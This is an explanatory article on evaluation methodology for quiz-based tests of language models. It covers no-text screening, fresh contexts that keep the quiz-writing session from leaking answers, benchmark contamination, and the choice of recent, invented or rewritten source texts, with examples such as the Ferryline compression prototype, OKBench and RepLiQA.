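# Keeping a language model's prior knowledge out of quiz-based evaluations: withheld quiz context and no-text screening

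## How a model can answer questions about a text it has not been shown

In a quiz-based evaluation, a language model receives a text, answers questions about it, and is scored on the share it answers correctly. Reading tests supply the whole text, and the score is meant to measure how well the model reads. Tests of summaries and compression supply a shortened version, and the score is meant to measure how much of the original survived. In both kinds of test, the source text is the full original that the questions are about. The question writer is the person or model that writes the questions and answer key, and the answering model is the one whose answers are scored.

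The score supports a conclusion about reading only if the answering model could not have got the answers some other way. Language models train on very large collections of text, much of it from the web, so they already have a lot of information before any quiz. One check is to ask the questions without the source text. This no-text test, which many papers call a closed-book test, gives a no-text score to compare with the full-text score that the same model gets with the whole source text. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives a small numerical example in which two systems both score 0.60 with a text, but without it one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The full-text scores alone don't show that the text raised the first system's score by 0.50 and the second's by only 0.10.

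### Routes to a right answer

Gorischek's *Knowledge Compressor* describes a 2026 prototype from GitHub Next, a research group at GitHub, that shortens technical documentation and uses a quiz to check that the content survives. The demonstration uses a synthetic article about Ferryline, a fictional build cache, which stores compiled software so that programmers don't have to compile the same code twice. One quiz question is when the cache starts and stops evicting stored files, and why the two thresholds differ. According to the article, eviction starts above 85 percent of capacity and stops at 70 percent, and the gap keeps eviction from running continuously.

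A model that finds those numbers in the article and reports them has done what the evaluator wants to measure, but a model can also reach the same answer by the other routes.

A model may remember a published text from its training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes a check for overlap between the model's training data and its tests. The check flagged more than 90 percent of the examples in three reading tests, QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP. In every overlap that the researchers inspected by hand, the training data contained the source text but not the questions and answers. They concluded that the model "gains only background information". This addresses the concern about memorized answers, but in a reading test the background information is the passage that the model is supposed to be reading for the first time.

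The model may also know the fact from somewhere else. For example, it can learn that people last walked on the Moon in December 1972 without seeing a particular article about the Apollo program. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) looked for such facts in the public training data of nanochat, a family of small models. They took 10,570 questions from SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. For each question, they retrieved up to 100 training documents, kept those that contained the answer, and had another model judge whether the surrounding words answered the question. They found support for 70.9 percent of the questions. The training data includes a lot of Wikipedia, so this figure probably includes both facts from the articles used in SQuAD and facts from other sources.

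Without any text, one model with 1.9 billion parameters got 11.4 percent of the supported questions right and 1.5 percent of the unsupported ones. In the larger models, no-text accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that appeared in more than fifty training documents as for answers that appeared in one to five. Even with the SQuAD passage supplied, the 1.9-billion-parameter model scored 67.2 percent on supported questions and 55.4 percent on the rest. Prior knowledge may therefore raise the full-text score too, though some of that gap could arise because the supported questions are easier. Answers that recur across many documents are likely to be short and common, which makes them easier to get right when scoring requires the exact words. When Gu and colleagues had a model judge the answers instead, the gap was smaller, with scores of 73.6 and 68.8 percent.

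A model has a more direct advantage if it saw the test question in training. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. They showed two OpenAI models each question with its correct answer, hid one of the wrong options, and asked for the missing text. ChatGPT reproduced the hidden option word for word 52 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 57 percent of the time. Knowing the subject helps little here, because a question has countless possible wrong answers. A single match can still be a natural guess, such as "Drug traffickers" in a question about threats to the United States from nonstate actors, so the high overall rate is stronger evidence that the models had seen the questions. In a plainer case, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026)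 reported in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, was in the training data of the open model Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error.

A model can sometimes answer from the question or its answer options alone. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe a multiple-choice item with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only these options can pick the soda can because it is the one drink, or can work out that the question is probably about recycling. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 87 percent accuracy on the commonsense test HellaSwag for a model trained to answer from the options alone. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images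 with ten options each, accuracy was 51 percent without the image or the question, compared with about 10 percent for blind guessing. Questions without options can also give away part of the answer. The Ferryline question about eviction mentions two separate thresholds, and an engineer could guess why a designer would want a gap between them, though the percentages are much harder to guess.

Besides its training, a language model can draw on its context, meaning the text available to it in the current session. If the model that wrote the Ferryline quiz took it in the same session, it would still have the quiz-generation context: the source text, the instructions, any drafts and reasoning, the answer key and the other questions. It could copy "85%" from the key even if the compressed article had lost the number. Seeing the questions together can also reveal answers. One Ferryline question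 asks how the cache decides which old files to delete, and the next asks why the team chose "its revision-retention policy instead of traversal-based collection". A model that sees both can infer much of the first answer from the second question.

Finally, a model can answer correctly by luck. On a quiz of 24 questions with four options each, blind guessing gets six right on average. Guesses are less likely to be right when answers are free text, as in the Ferryline quiz.

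### Test questions in the training data and ordinary knowledge

Prior knowledge is what a model can state or use from its training, without being shown it in the session. Contamination broadly means any route by which test material, or the facts needed to answer it, reached the model before or outside the intended reading. Item contamination means specifically that the test questions were in the training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) makes a related distinction between input contamination, where the training data contains only the input of a test example, and input-and-label contamination, where it also contains the answer.

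Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these cases. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, cite GPT-3's figure of over 90 percent as evidence that contamination is common, without mentioning that the overlaps OpenAI inspected were source texts and not questions. Balepur and colleagues apply a stricter rule. They search the web for each test question and flag it only if they find the question itself or a very close match, not just a page containing the knowledge behind the answer. By that rule, they still found 47 percent of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, online.

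Developers usually look for item contamination by searching the training data for copied strings. The developers of the K2-Horizon models (*K2-Horizon*, 2026) split each test item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a passage. They then search every training document for a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occurs in the item, and extend each match token by token. This catches verbatim copies of questions and passages, but they note that a paraphrased or translated item "will not be found".

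Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such searches miss. They collected semantic duplicates, which are training examples that differ in wording from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. They then ran standard filters on the duplicates they found for two programming tests, CodeForces and MBPP. The 13-token overlap rule from the GPT-3 work removed 6.09 percent of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.10 percent for MBPP. All the filters together removed 10.87 and 0.57 percent. The exact rates may not carry over from programming problems to reading questions, but string searches miss reworded text in both.

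These searches miss ordinary knowledge. For example, Gu and colleagues found a training document containing the sentence "No one has walked on the Moon since December 1972." The matching test question is about when anyone was last on the Moon, but it shares no run of eight words with that sentence. Deleting the document would make little sense, since developers want their models to know such things. The researchers needed public training data and a model to judge meaning to find the document, and many developers do not disclose their training data.

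Some methods need no access to the training data, but they also test for familiar wording. In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2025) give a model the original text of a test item, three versions with changed words, and the option of choosing none. A model trained on the item tends to pick the original, but there is no reason to expect this of a model that only learned the relevant fact, such as the date of the last Moon walk, from other texts.

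A no-text test shows whether the model can produce the answer, but not where the answer comes from. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) note of their own no-text results that a correct answer without the passage may come from general knowledge, earlier exposure to the content, cues in the question or coincidence. This ambiguity hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants to know whether a question measures reading.

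### Two safeguards in the Knowledge Compressor

The Knowledge Compressor combines a no-text test with fresh contexts, which are new sessions that contain nothing from earlier sessions except what the evaluator puts in. The system first extracts 24 questions, with expected answers, from the Ferryline article. It then screens the questions by discarding those the model can answer without the article. Gorischek mentions this screening only in the demonstration's activity log and does not report how many questions it removed. The system also tests whether the model can answer each question from the original article, using a fresh context each time, and drops those it cannot answer.

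An agent (a model that works in repeated steps with tools) then shortens the article. It runs the test questions against its drafts, and when a draft fails a question, it can restore the missing material. In the demonstration, it cut the article from 996 tokens to 480.

Without screening, the agent in this loop could delete a fact that the model already knows, and the quiz would not register the loss, because the model would answer the question correctly with any draft, even a blank one. The check against the original article prevents the opposite mistake of blaming the compression for a question that the article never answered. Both tests depend on the fresh context. In the session that wrote the quiz, the answer key would let the model answer questions that the article doesn't, and the article would still be available during the no-text test.

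A simpler remedy would be to tell the model to use only the supplied text. The Knowledge Compressor does this too, but Gorischek calls it "a helpful, though incomplete, technique" because the model might still guess or answer from its built-in knowledge. da Silva and Eicher also warn that the instruction does not guarantee that an answer came from the passage. In a small check with 36 questions and four models, they measured how well the models could answer without the passage. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards words shared with the reference answer, the mean score was 0.285 without the passage and 0.147 higher with the English passage. The score without the passage was therefore about two-thirds of the score with it. Because the scale gives credit for partial overlap, this does not mean that the models fully answered two-thirds of the questions. The check also does not show how often models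 disobey the instruction.

For that reason, Gorischek also focuses the evaluation on texts that are invented or newer than the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. But an invented article can still rest on real ideas. One Ferryline question asks why two clients that write to the same content key should not conflict. The expected answer is that keys are computed from the content, so identical keys should mean identical files. A model that knows how such storage systems generally work could probably give that answer without having seen any text about Ferryline.

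Other evaluators have built the same safeguards into larger tests. *100-LongBench* (2025), a test of reading long documents, excludes a question if the model's no-text score on it exceeds a threshold. *GACC-Bench* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a test of compressed text, gives each question to four models without the text and removes the question if any of them answers correctly. It also withholds the questions from the model that compresses the text, whereas the agent in the Knowledge Compressor can run the quiz as it works.

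The table pairs each route with the usual safeguard against it.

| Route to a right answer | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Reading the text | None needed; a full-text check in a fresh context confirms that this route is open |
| Remembering the article | Recent or invented source text; no-text test |
| Knowing the fact from elsewhere | Recent or invented facts; no-text test |
| Having seen the test question in training | Newly written questions; string search of the training data; no-text test |
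| Inferring the answer from the question or its options | Review of the wording and options; no-text test |
| Leakage from the session that wrote the quiz | Fresh context for the answering model |
| Luck | Comparison with the chance score; repeated attempts |

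## Choosing or altering the source text so that the model cannot know it

A model that has never learned what an article contains cannot answer questions about it from memory. To get such articles, evaluators collect texts that appeared after the training cutoff, write texts about things that do not exist, or change the facts in real texts. All three methods keep the model from recalling the article itself, but they differ in how well they keep it from using knowledge of the same facts from elsewhere, how long the protection lasts, and how closely the test resembles ordinary reading.

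### Texts newer than the training cutoff

The simplest method is to collect recent documents. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that writes quizzes from any documents a user supplies. To test it, the team assembled Tempora-0325, a collection of 7,368 public documents that appeared after March 1, 2025, including government, corporate, legal and medical texts, sports reports, news and blogs. The paper came out at the start of April 2025, so the documents were at most about a month old, and developers had almost certainly finished collecting training data for the 26 models in the study before the documents appeared.

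In another experiment in the same paper, Shashidhar and colleagues generated new versions of seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each. No model could have trained on those questions, so they guard against item contamination. But language models usually train on Wikipedia, so correct answers wouldn't show that a model had read the pages during the test. That was acceptable for imitating MMLU, which tests knowledge, but it would be a flaw in a reading test.

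*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process using news. It collects articles published in the previous 24 hours on 29 news sites. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes five four-option multiple-choice questions about each article, and a second prompt discards unclear ones. The quiz for March 22, 2025 had 2,350 questions and cost $4.21 to produce.

GPT-4.1 was instructed to write questions that only someone with the article could answer, but GPT-4o still scored 60.0 percent without the articles, compared with 96.6 percent with them. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

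A new article can contain many old facts that a model already knows. Reporters include background, and a question writer can pick it as easily as the news. One question from February 2025 was about which hospital admitted Pope Francis on February 14, which was news. Another was about the year he had part of a lung removed, which was 1957. Human reviewers rejected a question about the birth date of the boxer George Foreman, which would naturally appear in obituaries after his death on March 21, 2025. Long-running stories cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues point out that a model may already know a lot about an election that has been in the news for months.

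When four reviewers checked 200 questions from a later quiz, they found 92 percent clear, but only 66 percent both clear and fresh. The automatic check was unlikely to catch the stale ones, because its criteria (no references to "the article", clear dates, full names and no ambiguity) cover only clarity. A freshness rule would help, but it may be hard to apply. Two reviewers judged each of 40 questions, and both called the question stale in only two cases. One reviewer asked whether the contents of a bill from May are fresh if no newspaper described them until a vote in July.

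Stale facts explain only part of the 60 percent. In an open-ended version of the quiz, GPT-4o scored 17.7 percent without the articles and 91.8 percent with them. Part of the drop from 60 percent may come from strict scoring, which required the exact words apart from capitals and punctuation. But much of the multiple-choice score probably came from the options, which also let a model recognize a fact it could not have produced unprompted. Recent news therefore protects an open-ended quiz much better than a multiple-choice one.

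*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a stricter use of recent facts to test search agents, which are language models that look for answers on the web. Its developers first tested six models without search tools on BrowseComp, an existing test whose questions are supposed to require long searches. Each model had four attempts at each question, and the best, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5 percent correctly at least once. The developers argue that agents often use the web to verify what they already know, so prior knowledge is mistaken for search ability in their scores.

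The researchers support the argument with two more experiments. In one, they let the agents search but removed every document that supported the right answer. The agents scored 6.2 percent on average, compared with 26.1 percent for the same models with no tools. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the remaining documents included misleading ones that resembled the right ones and may have drawn the agents away from answers they knew. In the other, more direct experiment, they traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had found.

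The new test has 335 human-written questions, each of which depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the test was built. The developers also excluded widely covered events, because companies can add famous news to a model within days through further training. Reviewers then looked for older pages that could replace each recent page in the chain of evidence, and threw out the question if every recent page could be replaced. This deals with the weakness in OKBench, because the reviewers check the age of the fact and not just of the page.

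The final answer can still be old. One question asks what year someone found a certain flaw in an email marketing tool, and the answer is 2020. To identify that flaw, the agent first has to find a different flaw that became public in 2026.

Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent on the new questions. With tools, scores ranged from 28 to 43 percent, compared with 51 to 77 percent on BrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2 overtook GLM 5.1, because it fell only from 51.4 to 37.6 percent while GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0 to 33.9. Harder questions could also have caused the drop, so the developers had people try both tests using web search. These people solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones, so the models' lack of prior knowledge is the more likely explanation.

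This protection lasts only until developers train a new model. Shashidhar and colleagues publicly released Tempora-0325, along with more than 150,000 questions and answers about it. The training data for a model built in 2026 may include the documents, later coverage of the same events, and the questions.

The protection also runs out at different times for different models. If one model has a training cutoff in January and another in June, an article from March is new only to the first, which gives the second an unfair advantage. An evaluator therefore needs texts newer than the latest cutoff among the models being compared. Cheap quizzes like those of Li and colleagues make this practical, but the March and September quizzes contain different questions, so the evaluator has to run an old model and a new one on the same quiz to compare them. Each OKBench quiz therefore has a signature that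 records the date, the model that wrote it and the settings, so that other researchers can reuse exactly the same version.

### Invented texts

An evaluator who invents the source text avoids, in principle, the problem of old facts in new articles. *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) is the largest collection of this kind. A contractor's writers produced its 17,954 documents, each about a thousand words long. The documents describe imaginary people, places and events in the style of local news, company policies, cybersecurity reports and similar material. The writers used random name generators and searched online to make sure that the names did not belong to real people.

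Other workers wrote five questions for each document, for a total of 89,770 question-answer pairs. They saw only an automatic summary, so they sometimes asked about things the full document never mentions. About a fifth of the questions have no answer in the document, and the correct response is to say so.

Monteiro and colleagues compared the first part of the collection with the Wikipedia portion of TriviaQA, a well-known set of trivia questions with supporting documents. The table gives recall, the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. The RepLiQA column leaves out the unanswerable questions.

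| Model | TriviaQA, with document | TriviaQA, no document | RepLiQA, no document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 26.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 82.9 | 34.7 |

Three of the four models did slightly better on TriviaQA without the text, so the test measures almost nothing about how well these models read. Their recall without the document was far lower on RepLiQA. Even those lower scores overstate what the models knew, because a long answer can raise recall by happening to share words with the reference answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest recall without the document, but it matched the reference answer exactly only 0.02 percent of the time. Some of the invented questions could also be guessed.

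Even with the documents, the models scored lower on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA. Command R+, for example, had a recall of 86.5 percent on TriviaQA and 46.4 percent on RepLiQA. Monteiro and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that models rely on memory more than on reading. That may be partly right, but TriviaQA answers are mostly short names, while RepLiQA answers are often whole sentences, which are harder to reproduce word for word. The scores without documents are better evidence about prior knowledge.

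Once invented texts are public, models can train on them too. To delay this, Monteiro and colleagues divided RepLiQA at random into five parts and released the first in June 2024 and the others one at a time, every two months from December 2024 to June 2025. They also proposed a measure called the leakage gap, which is a model's score on the first part minus its score on the newest. Because the division was random, a model that has seen none of the parts should do about equally well on all of them. If a model scores 70 percent on the first part and 61 percent on the newest, the nine-point gap suggests that it trained on the first.

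All five parts have been public since June 2025, so a model could have trained on every one of them and show no gap. A text can also leak before it is published. The researchers treated the first part as possibly leaked from May 2024 because they had already sent it to outside companies that run models.

Human writing is expensive. The contractor's workers earned a total of 620 rupees (about seven US dollars) for each document with its questions, answers and checks, which is more than an entire OKBench quiz costs. It is also hard to be sure that people wrote the documents. The contractor said that its writers used no language model, but 25 documents end with a remark that the conclusion was left out at the user's request, and another 130 seem to contain unfilled blanks such as "[Your Company]". Monteiro and colleagues ran a detector for machine-written text, but the results were inconclusive.

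The alternative is to have a model invent the texts openly. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues did this in *FICTIONALQA* (2025) to study how models memorize facts during training. GPT-4o wrote 100 short premises for fictional events and expanded each into a sheet of made-up facts. It then wrote 15 documents from each sheet, including news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. Finally, it wrote five questions per document, or 7,500 in total. The researchers removed exact duplicates and questions that GPT-4o could answer without the document, which left 3,036.

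To prevent repetition, the researchers had written prompts that supplied random words and a year for each premise and told the model to avoid stock science fiction such as time travel. They still found many duplicate questions, and a training experiment suggests that the events themselves had too much in common. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two-thirds of the events, then gave it multiple-choice questions about all of them. Accuracy rose from 31.9 to 45.3 percent on the events in the training documents and from 30.5 to 43.4 percent on the events left out of training.

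Some of this gain came from poor answer options. The phrase "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in about a third of the questions, and the model learned to stop choosing it. But this explains at most 54 of the 183 newly correct answers about unseen events. Most of the rest probably came from general patterns in how GPT-4o invents things.

If the documents in an invented collection are too alike, a model that trains on the released part may also improve on the part kept secret. A comparison such as the leakage gap would then underestimate how much the release had helped the model.

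Texts that a model invents may also be too simple. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026), a paper on making training data that teaches models to use documents, reports that documents written from scratch by language models were "logically simple and heavily homogeneous" and that training on them helped little. Such documents could also weaken a quiz. If a document contains a few plain facts and little reasoning connecting them, a model can read or shorten it without the skill that a real manual or court opinion would demand.

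Experts can write more elaborate invented material. CL-bench, which Dou and colleagues released in 2026, has 1,899 tasks in which a model must learn rules, facts or procedures from a long context and apply them. The contexts are fictional, altered from real material, or based on new or obscure knowledge. Without the context, GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks.

That figure shows that GPT-5.1 could not complete the tasks from memory, but it does not show how much of the material the model already knew. A model solves a CL-bench task only if its answer satisfies every item on a checklist, so a model that knows half of the material gets no credit. *Learning to Learn from Context* reports that strong models solve fewer than 30 percent of the tasks even with the context.

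### Real texts with changed facts

A third method keeps the structure of a real document but changes what it says. Hermann and colleagues used an early version in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015). They built a large reading test from CNN and Daily Mail website articles, each published with a few summary bullet points. They turned a bullet point into a question by deleting a name, which the model had to fill in from the article.

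They noticed that a model could often answer the question without the article. If a Daily Mail headline is about a way to beat breast X, a model can guess that X is cancer. So they replaced the names in each article and question with neutral markers, such as "entity 23", and shuffled the markers for every example. The same person might be entity 23 in one article and entity 7 in the next, so a model could not learn facts about a marker and use them in another article.

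Replacing names with numbered markers worked well for the models of the time, which learned only from the training articles. A current language model has much more prior knowledge, and can work out the name if a passage says that entity 4 was the first person to walk on the Moon. The markers also remove information that ordinary readers use, such as whether a name belongs to a woman, a city or a company, which makes the test less like normal reading.

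LastingBench (Fang et al., 2025), a method for repairing an existing test whose answers models already know, changes facts as well as names. The researchers alter parts of the context to find where a model's prior knowledge gives it the answer, then rewrite those parts to state something false. In an article about the Apollo program, for example, an evaluator could move the last Moon walk from December 1972 to another date and change the answer key to match, so that a model that answers "1972" is wrong. This lets the evaluator keep most of a good test that would otherwise be useless.

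For *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark Team collected 3,515 public documents, including internet standards, company filings, court opinions and handbooks. It preferred documents from the previous six months. The team then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to rewrite whole documents by renaming people, organizations and other entities, changing numbers, renumbering sections and shuffling lists.

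Changing the numbers makes remembered values wrong, and changing the names makes the document harder to recognize. Changing section numbers and list orders matters only for questions about where something is or which item comes first. None of these changes stops a model from answering from general understanding, as with the Ferryline question about identical content keys. Even after the rewriting, 32.5 percent of the generated samples failed a later check that tested the model with and without the document, though a sample could also fail because the model did badly with the document.

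The team also reports a small audit of the rewriting. Without any document, a model correctly answered every question about a well-known technical standard. After the team rewrote the standard, the model scored nearly zero without seeing the new version. The team attributes this to a conflict between the model's memorized knowledge and the new entities.

The audit shows that the rewriting worked for that document, but it covers only one. The score dropped because the rewriting changed the correct answers, while the model's prior knowledge stayed the same. Suppose the original standard requires a client to wait 30 seconds before retrying, and the rewritten one changes the wait to 45. A model without the document answers 30 both times, which is correct only for the original.

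That knowledge can interfere even when the model has the document. If it reads the rewritten standard and still answers 30, it may have missed the sentence, or it may have read the sentence and relied on its memory instead. *LiveBrowseComp* cites Du and colleagues, who found that models can favor prior knowledge even when the context contains the evidence. A model might also point out that the document gives 45 but the real standard gives 30, and the evaluator has to decide in advance how to score that answer.

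In a test of compression, this can happen in two places. The model that shortens the text may "correct" 45 back to 30, or the answering model may read 45 in the shortened text and answer 30 anyway. The evaluator can tell which happened by looking at the shortened text.

Keeping the original answers next to the new ones also helps show which errors come from prior knowledge. If a model gets 80 of 100 rewritten questions right, gives the original answer to 15, and gives some other wrong answer to five, the 15 point to interference and the five are more likely to be ordinary reading errors. Recent or invented texts usually have no original answer, so this kind of interference is harder to see but should also be rarer.

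An evaluator can reduce the clash by changing more of the document, so that the model no longer recognizes it. But each change may make the text contradict itself. If the rewriting model alters three figures in a company's accounts but not the total, a careful reader will find two answers to the same question. The AllSpark Team acknowledges that its rewriting is imperfect. Such errors may do little harm in training data, but in a test, someone should check that each answer still follows from the altered text.

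### Which kind of text to use

Recent real texts are usually the best choice for testing how well a model reads or compresses the documents people give it. They have the length, untidiness and reasoning of real documents, and nothing in them contradicts what the model knows. The evaluator should ask about facts that are themselves new, prefer free answers to multiple choice, and replace the texts whenever a newer model joins the comparison. A company can also use its own unpublished documents, which may be years old and still unknown to the model, as long as they have not gone to a provider that trains on them.

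Tests of search agents also need recent facts, because an invented event has no trace on the web and an agent can look for it only in a closed collection that the evaluator built. These facts should be obscure as well as new.

Invented texts are better for a test that must last for years, such as one that tracks progress across generations of models. This works only if the evaluator keeps the texts private and is careful about which companies process them. Texts from several writers or several models are safer than a large collection from one. A smaller set of complicated documents is likely to be more useful than thousands of simple ones.

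Rewritten texts suit two narrower purposes. They can keep an established test usable when writing a new one would cost too much. They can also show whether a model follows a document that contradicts its memory, which matters for a company whose rules differ from the usual ones. This second use measures how much the model's memory interferes with its reading. Recent or invented texts avoid most of that interference, so they are better suited to a plain test of reading.

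The evaluator still needs the no-text test, whichever kind of source text they choose. GPT-4o could answer more than half of OKBench's multiple-choice questions without the articles, even though the articles were only a day old.

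## Writing the quiz and keeping its context away from the model being tested

Even a model that cannot know the source text can get the answers from the session that produced the quiz. To prevent this, the evaluator divides the work into four steps and gives each step only the material it needs.

The question writer reads the source text and writes the questions and the answer key, which the evaluator saves in separate files. In the no-text test, the answering model gets one question in a new session and nothing else. In the scored run, it gets the same question in another new session, along with the text under test, either the source text or a summary of it. A grader (a person, a program or another model) then compares each answer with the key.

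| Material | Question writer | Answering model, no-text test | Answering model, scored run | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | Yes | No | Only if it is the text under test | Only to settle a disputed answer |
| Summary or compressed version | No | No | Only if it is the text under test | No |
| Instructions for writing the quiz | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drafts and reasoning | Yes | No | No | No |
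| Answer key | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The question being answered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The other questions | Yes | No | No | No |

The list includes the instructions because they can contain hints. If a prompt tells the writer to ask about the two eviction thresholds in the Ferryline article, anyone who sees the prompt learns that there are two thresholds.

The grader needs the key even when it knows the subject well. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) includes a question about the length of the India-Bangladesh border. The BBC article gave 2,500 miles, the usual figure is 4,096 kilometers, and the two figures matched different answer options. A grader that relied on its own knowledge would mark the article's answer wrong. It is also better not to tell the grader whether an answer comes from the no-text test or the scored run, since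 a grader that expects the model to know nothing may read the answers less generously.

### What it means to exclude the context

An evaluator who reports excluding the quiz-generation context may mean several different things, and doing one of them does not guarantee the others.

Each answer needs a fresh context, not just each quiz, because one question can reveal the answer to another, as the Ferryline questions about deleting old files do. Separate sessions use more tokens because the evaluator has to send the text again each time. For 24 questions about a 996-token article, that means sending about 24,000 tokens of article instead of about 1,000.

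The evaluator also needs to keep the source article out of the no-text test. The same program usually runs the tests with and without the article, so it may attach the article by mistake even in a fresh context. To check for this, the evaluator can save the exact prompts and search them for a few sentences from the article.

The answering model should also have no access to the answer key or the writer's reasoning. Either can leak to the model if the evaluator stores each question in the same record as its answer. Suzgun and colleagues audited their quiz and found one answer field that contained leftover text from the question generator instead of a letter. If that text had been in a question field, the models would have seen some of the writer's reasoning.

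Finally, the question writer should not have seen the summary or compressed version under test. A writer that has seen it may ask mostly about what the summary kept, which would raise the score, or look for what the summary lost, which would lower the score.

### Questions from the source, a reference or the summary

Researchers have tried several sources for the questions used to evaluate automatic summaries. QAEval, which Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020) introduced in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, uses a reference summary, written by a person as the standard for comparison. A program picks out noun phrases in the reference, and a model turns each one into a question. The sentence "Several churches in Baghdad have been attacked", for example, can produce a question about where the attacks happened. A second model then answers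 each question from the summary under test or marks it unanswerable. The score is based on how many of its answers match the reference.

This second model can return only words that appear in the summary, so it cannot answer from memory. An evaluator who replaces it with a current language model needs to add a no-text test, which QAEval did not require, because the new model can draw on what it already knows.

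QAEval's questions cover only what the reference writer chose to keep, so a summary gets no credit for preserving other important facts. Averaging over several references reduces this bias. Two of the three datasets in the study have four references for each set of documents, but the third has only one. QAEval can also miss false statements that no question covers. Deutsch and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the summaries were faithful to their sources.

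The kind of phrase the questions ask for also affects how much of a text the quiz covers. In a check on 20 reference summaries, questions about noun phrases covered 91 percent of the pieces of information that human annotators had marked, while questions about names alone covered 57 percent. A quiz that asks mainly for names, which are easy to grade, would miss a lot of what a text conveys.

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) scores a summary without comparing it to a reference summary. It draws one set of questions from the source text and looks for the answers in the summary, which measures how much of the source the summary kept. It draws another set from the summary and answers it from the source, which measures whether the summary is accurate. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two results, which is low if either result is low.

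Suppose an article contains 20 equally important facts and a summary keeps four of them accurately. With one question per fact, the questions written from the summary give a score of 1, because all four facts are in the source. The questions written from the source give 4/20, or 0.2. The harmonic mean of the two scores is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 1.2, or about 0.33. An evaluator who used only the questions from the summary would give a perfect score to a summary that omits 80 percent of the facts.

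Scialom and colleagues also found a difference between the two sets when they compared scores with expert ratings of news summaries. Scores from the source questions correlated at 0.376 with ratings of relevance and 0.305 with ratings of factual consistency. Scores from the summary questions correlated at 0.222 with relevance and 0.465 with factual consistency.

Questions drawn from the source are also biased, because a trivial detail can count as much as the main point. Scialom and colleagues tried to correct this by training a model to give more weight to questions that human-written summaries usually answer. The correlation with relevance rose only from 0.375 to 0.392, and the weights bring back some of the dependence on human summaries that QuestEval otherwise avoids. The source questions also check only whether the summary seems to contain an answer, not whether the answer is right.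 If a compressed Ferryline article changed 85 percent to 75, this half of the score might miss the error, but a question drawn from the compressed article would catch it.

To test compression, an evaluator should write the questions from the source text, preferably before the compressed version exists, and grade the answers against the answer key. A second set of questions, written from the compressed version and scored separately, can check for invented statements. With a combined score, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the compressed text had lost information or gained errors.

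### Questions that refer to the article or explain too much

The same questions have to make sense with and without the source text. Suppose a quiz asks, "According to the article, when did people last walk on the Moon?" In the no-text test, a model that knows the date may reply that it has no article. The evaluator would record a failure and keep the question, even though the model could have answered it from memory. A question about what "the authors" found is worse, because no one could tell which authors it means without the text.

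An automatic filter can remove the most obvious cases. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, describe a system that turns scientific papers into reasoning questions for training models. It checks each question against 21 text patterns, ignoring capital letters, and discards the question if even one matches. The patterns fall into five groups:

- names for the source, such as "the paper", "the study" and "the authors"
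- mentions of supplied material, such as "provided text" and "provided context"
- mentions of evidence inside the source, such as "supporting facts"
- phrases such as "the text states" and "the text shows"
- references to parts of a document

Such patterns take little compute and give the same result every time, but they catch only explicit phrases. They would miss "When did the company open its second factory?", even though a reader without the text cannot tell which company the question is about. The patterns can also remove good questions, such as one about a named study that anyone could look up.

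SPARK therefore has a language model check the questions again later, which rejected about 42,000 of 283,000 question-answer pairs, mostly because the answer did not fit the paper. Only about 3,300 pairs were rejected because the question depended on missing context, which is 7.92 percent of the rejections and just over 1 percent of the pairs checked. Human experts judged that 98 percent of a sample of 300 questions could stand alone.

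A language model can also do the first check. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches screenshots of web pages and trains its search model on questions that a language model writes about the pages. A model discards questions that refer to their source page, such as one that ends "listed in the screenshot?" It then answers each remaining question from the screenshot alone, and the system keeps only the questions it answers correctly.

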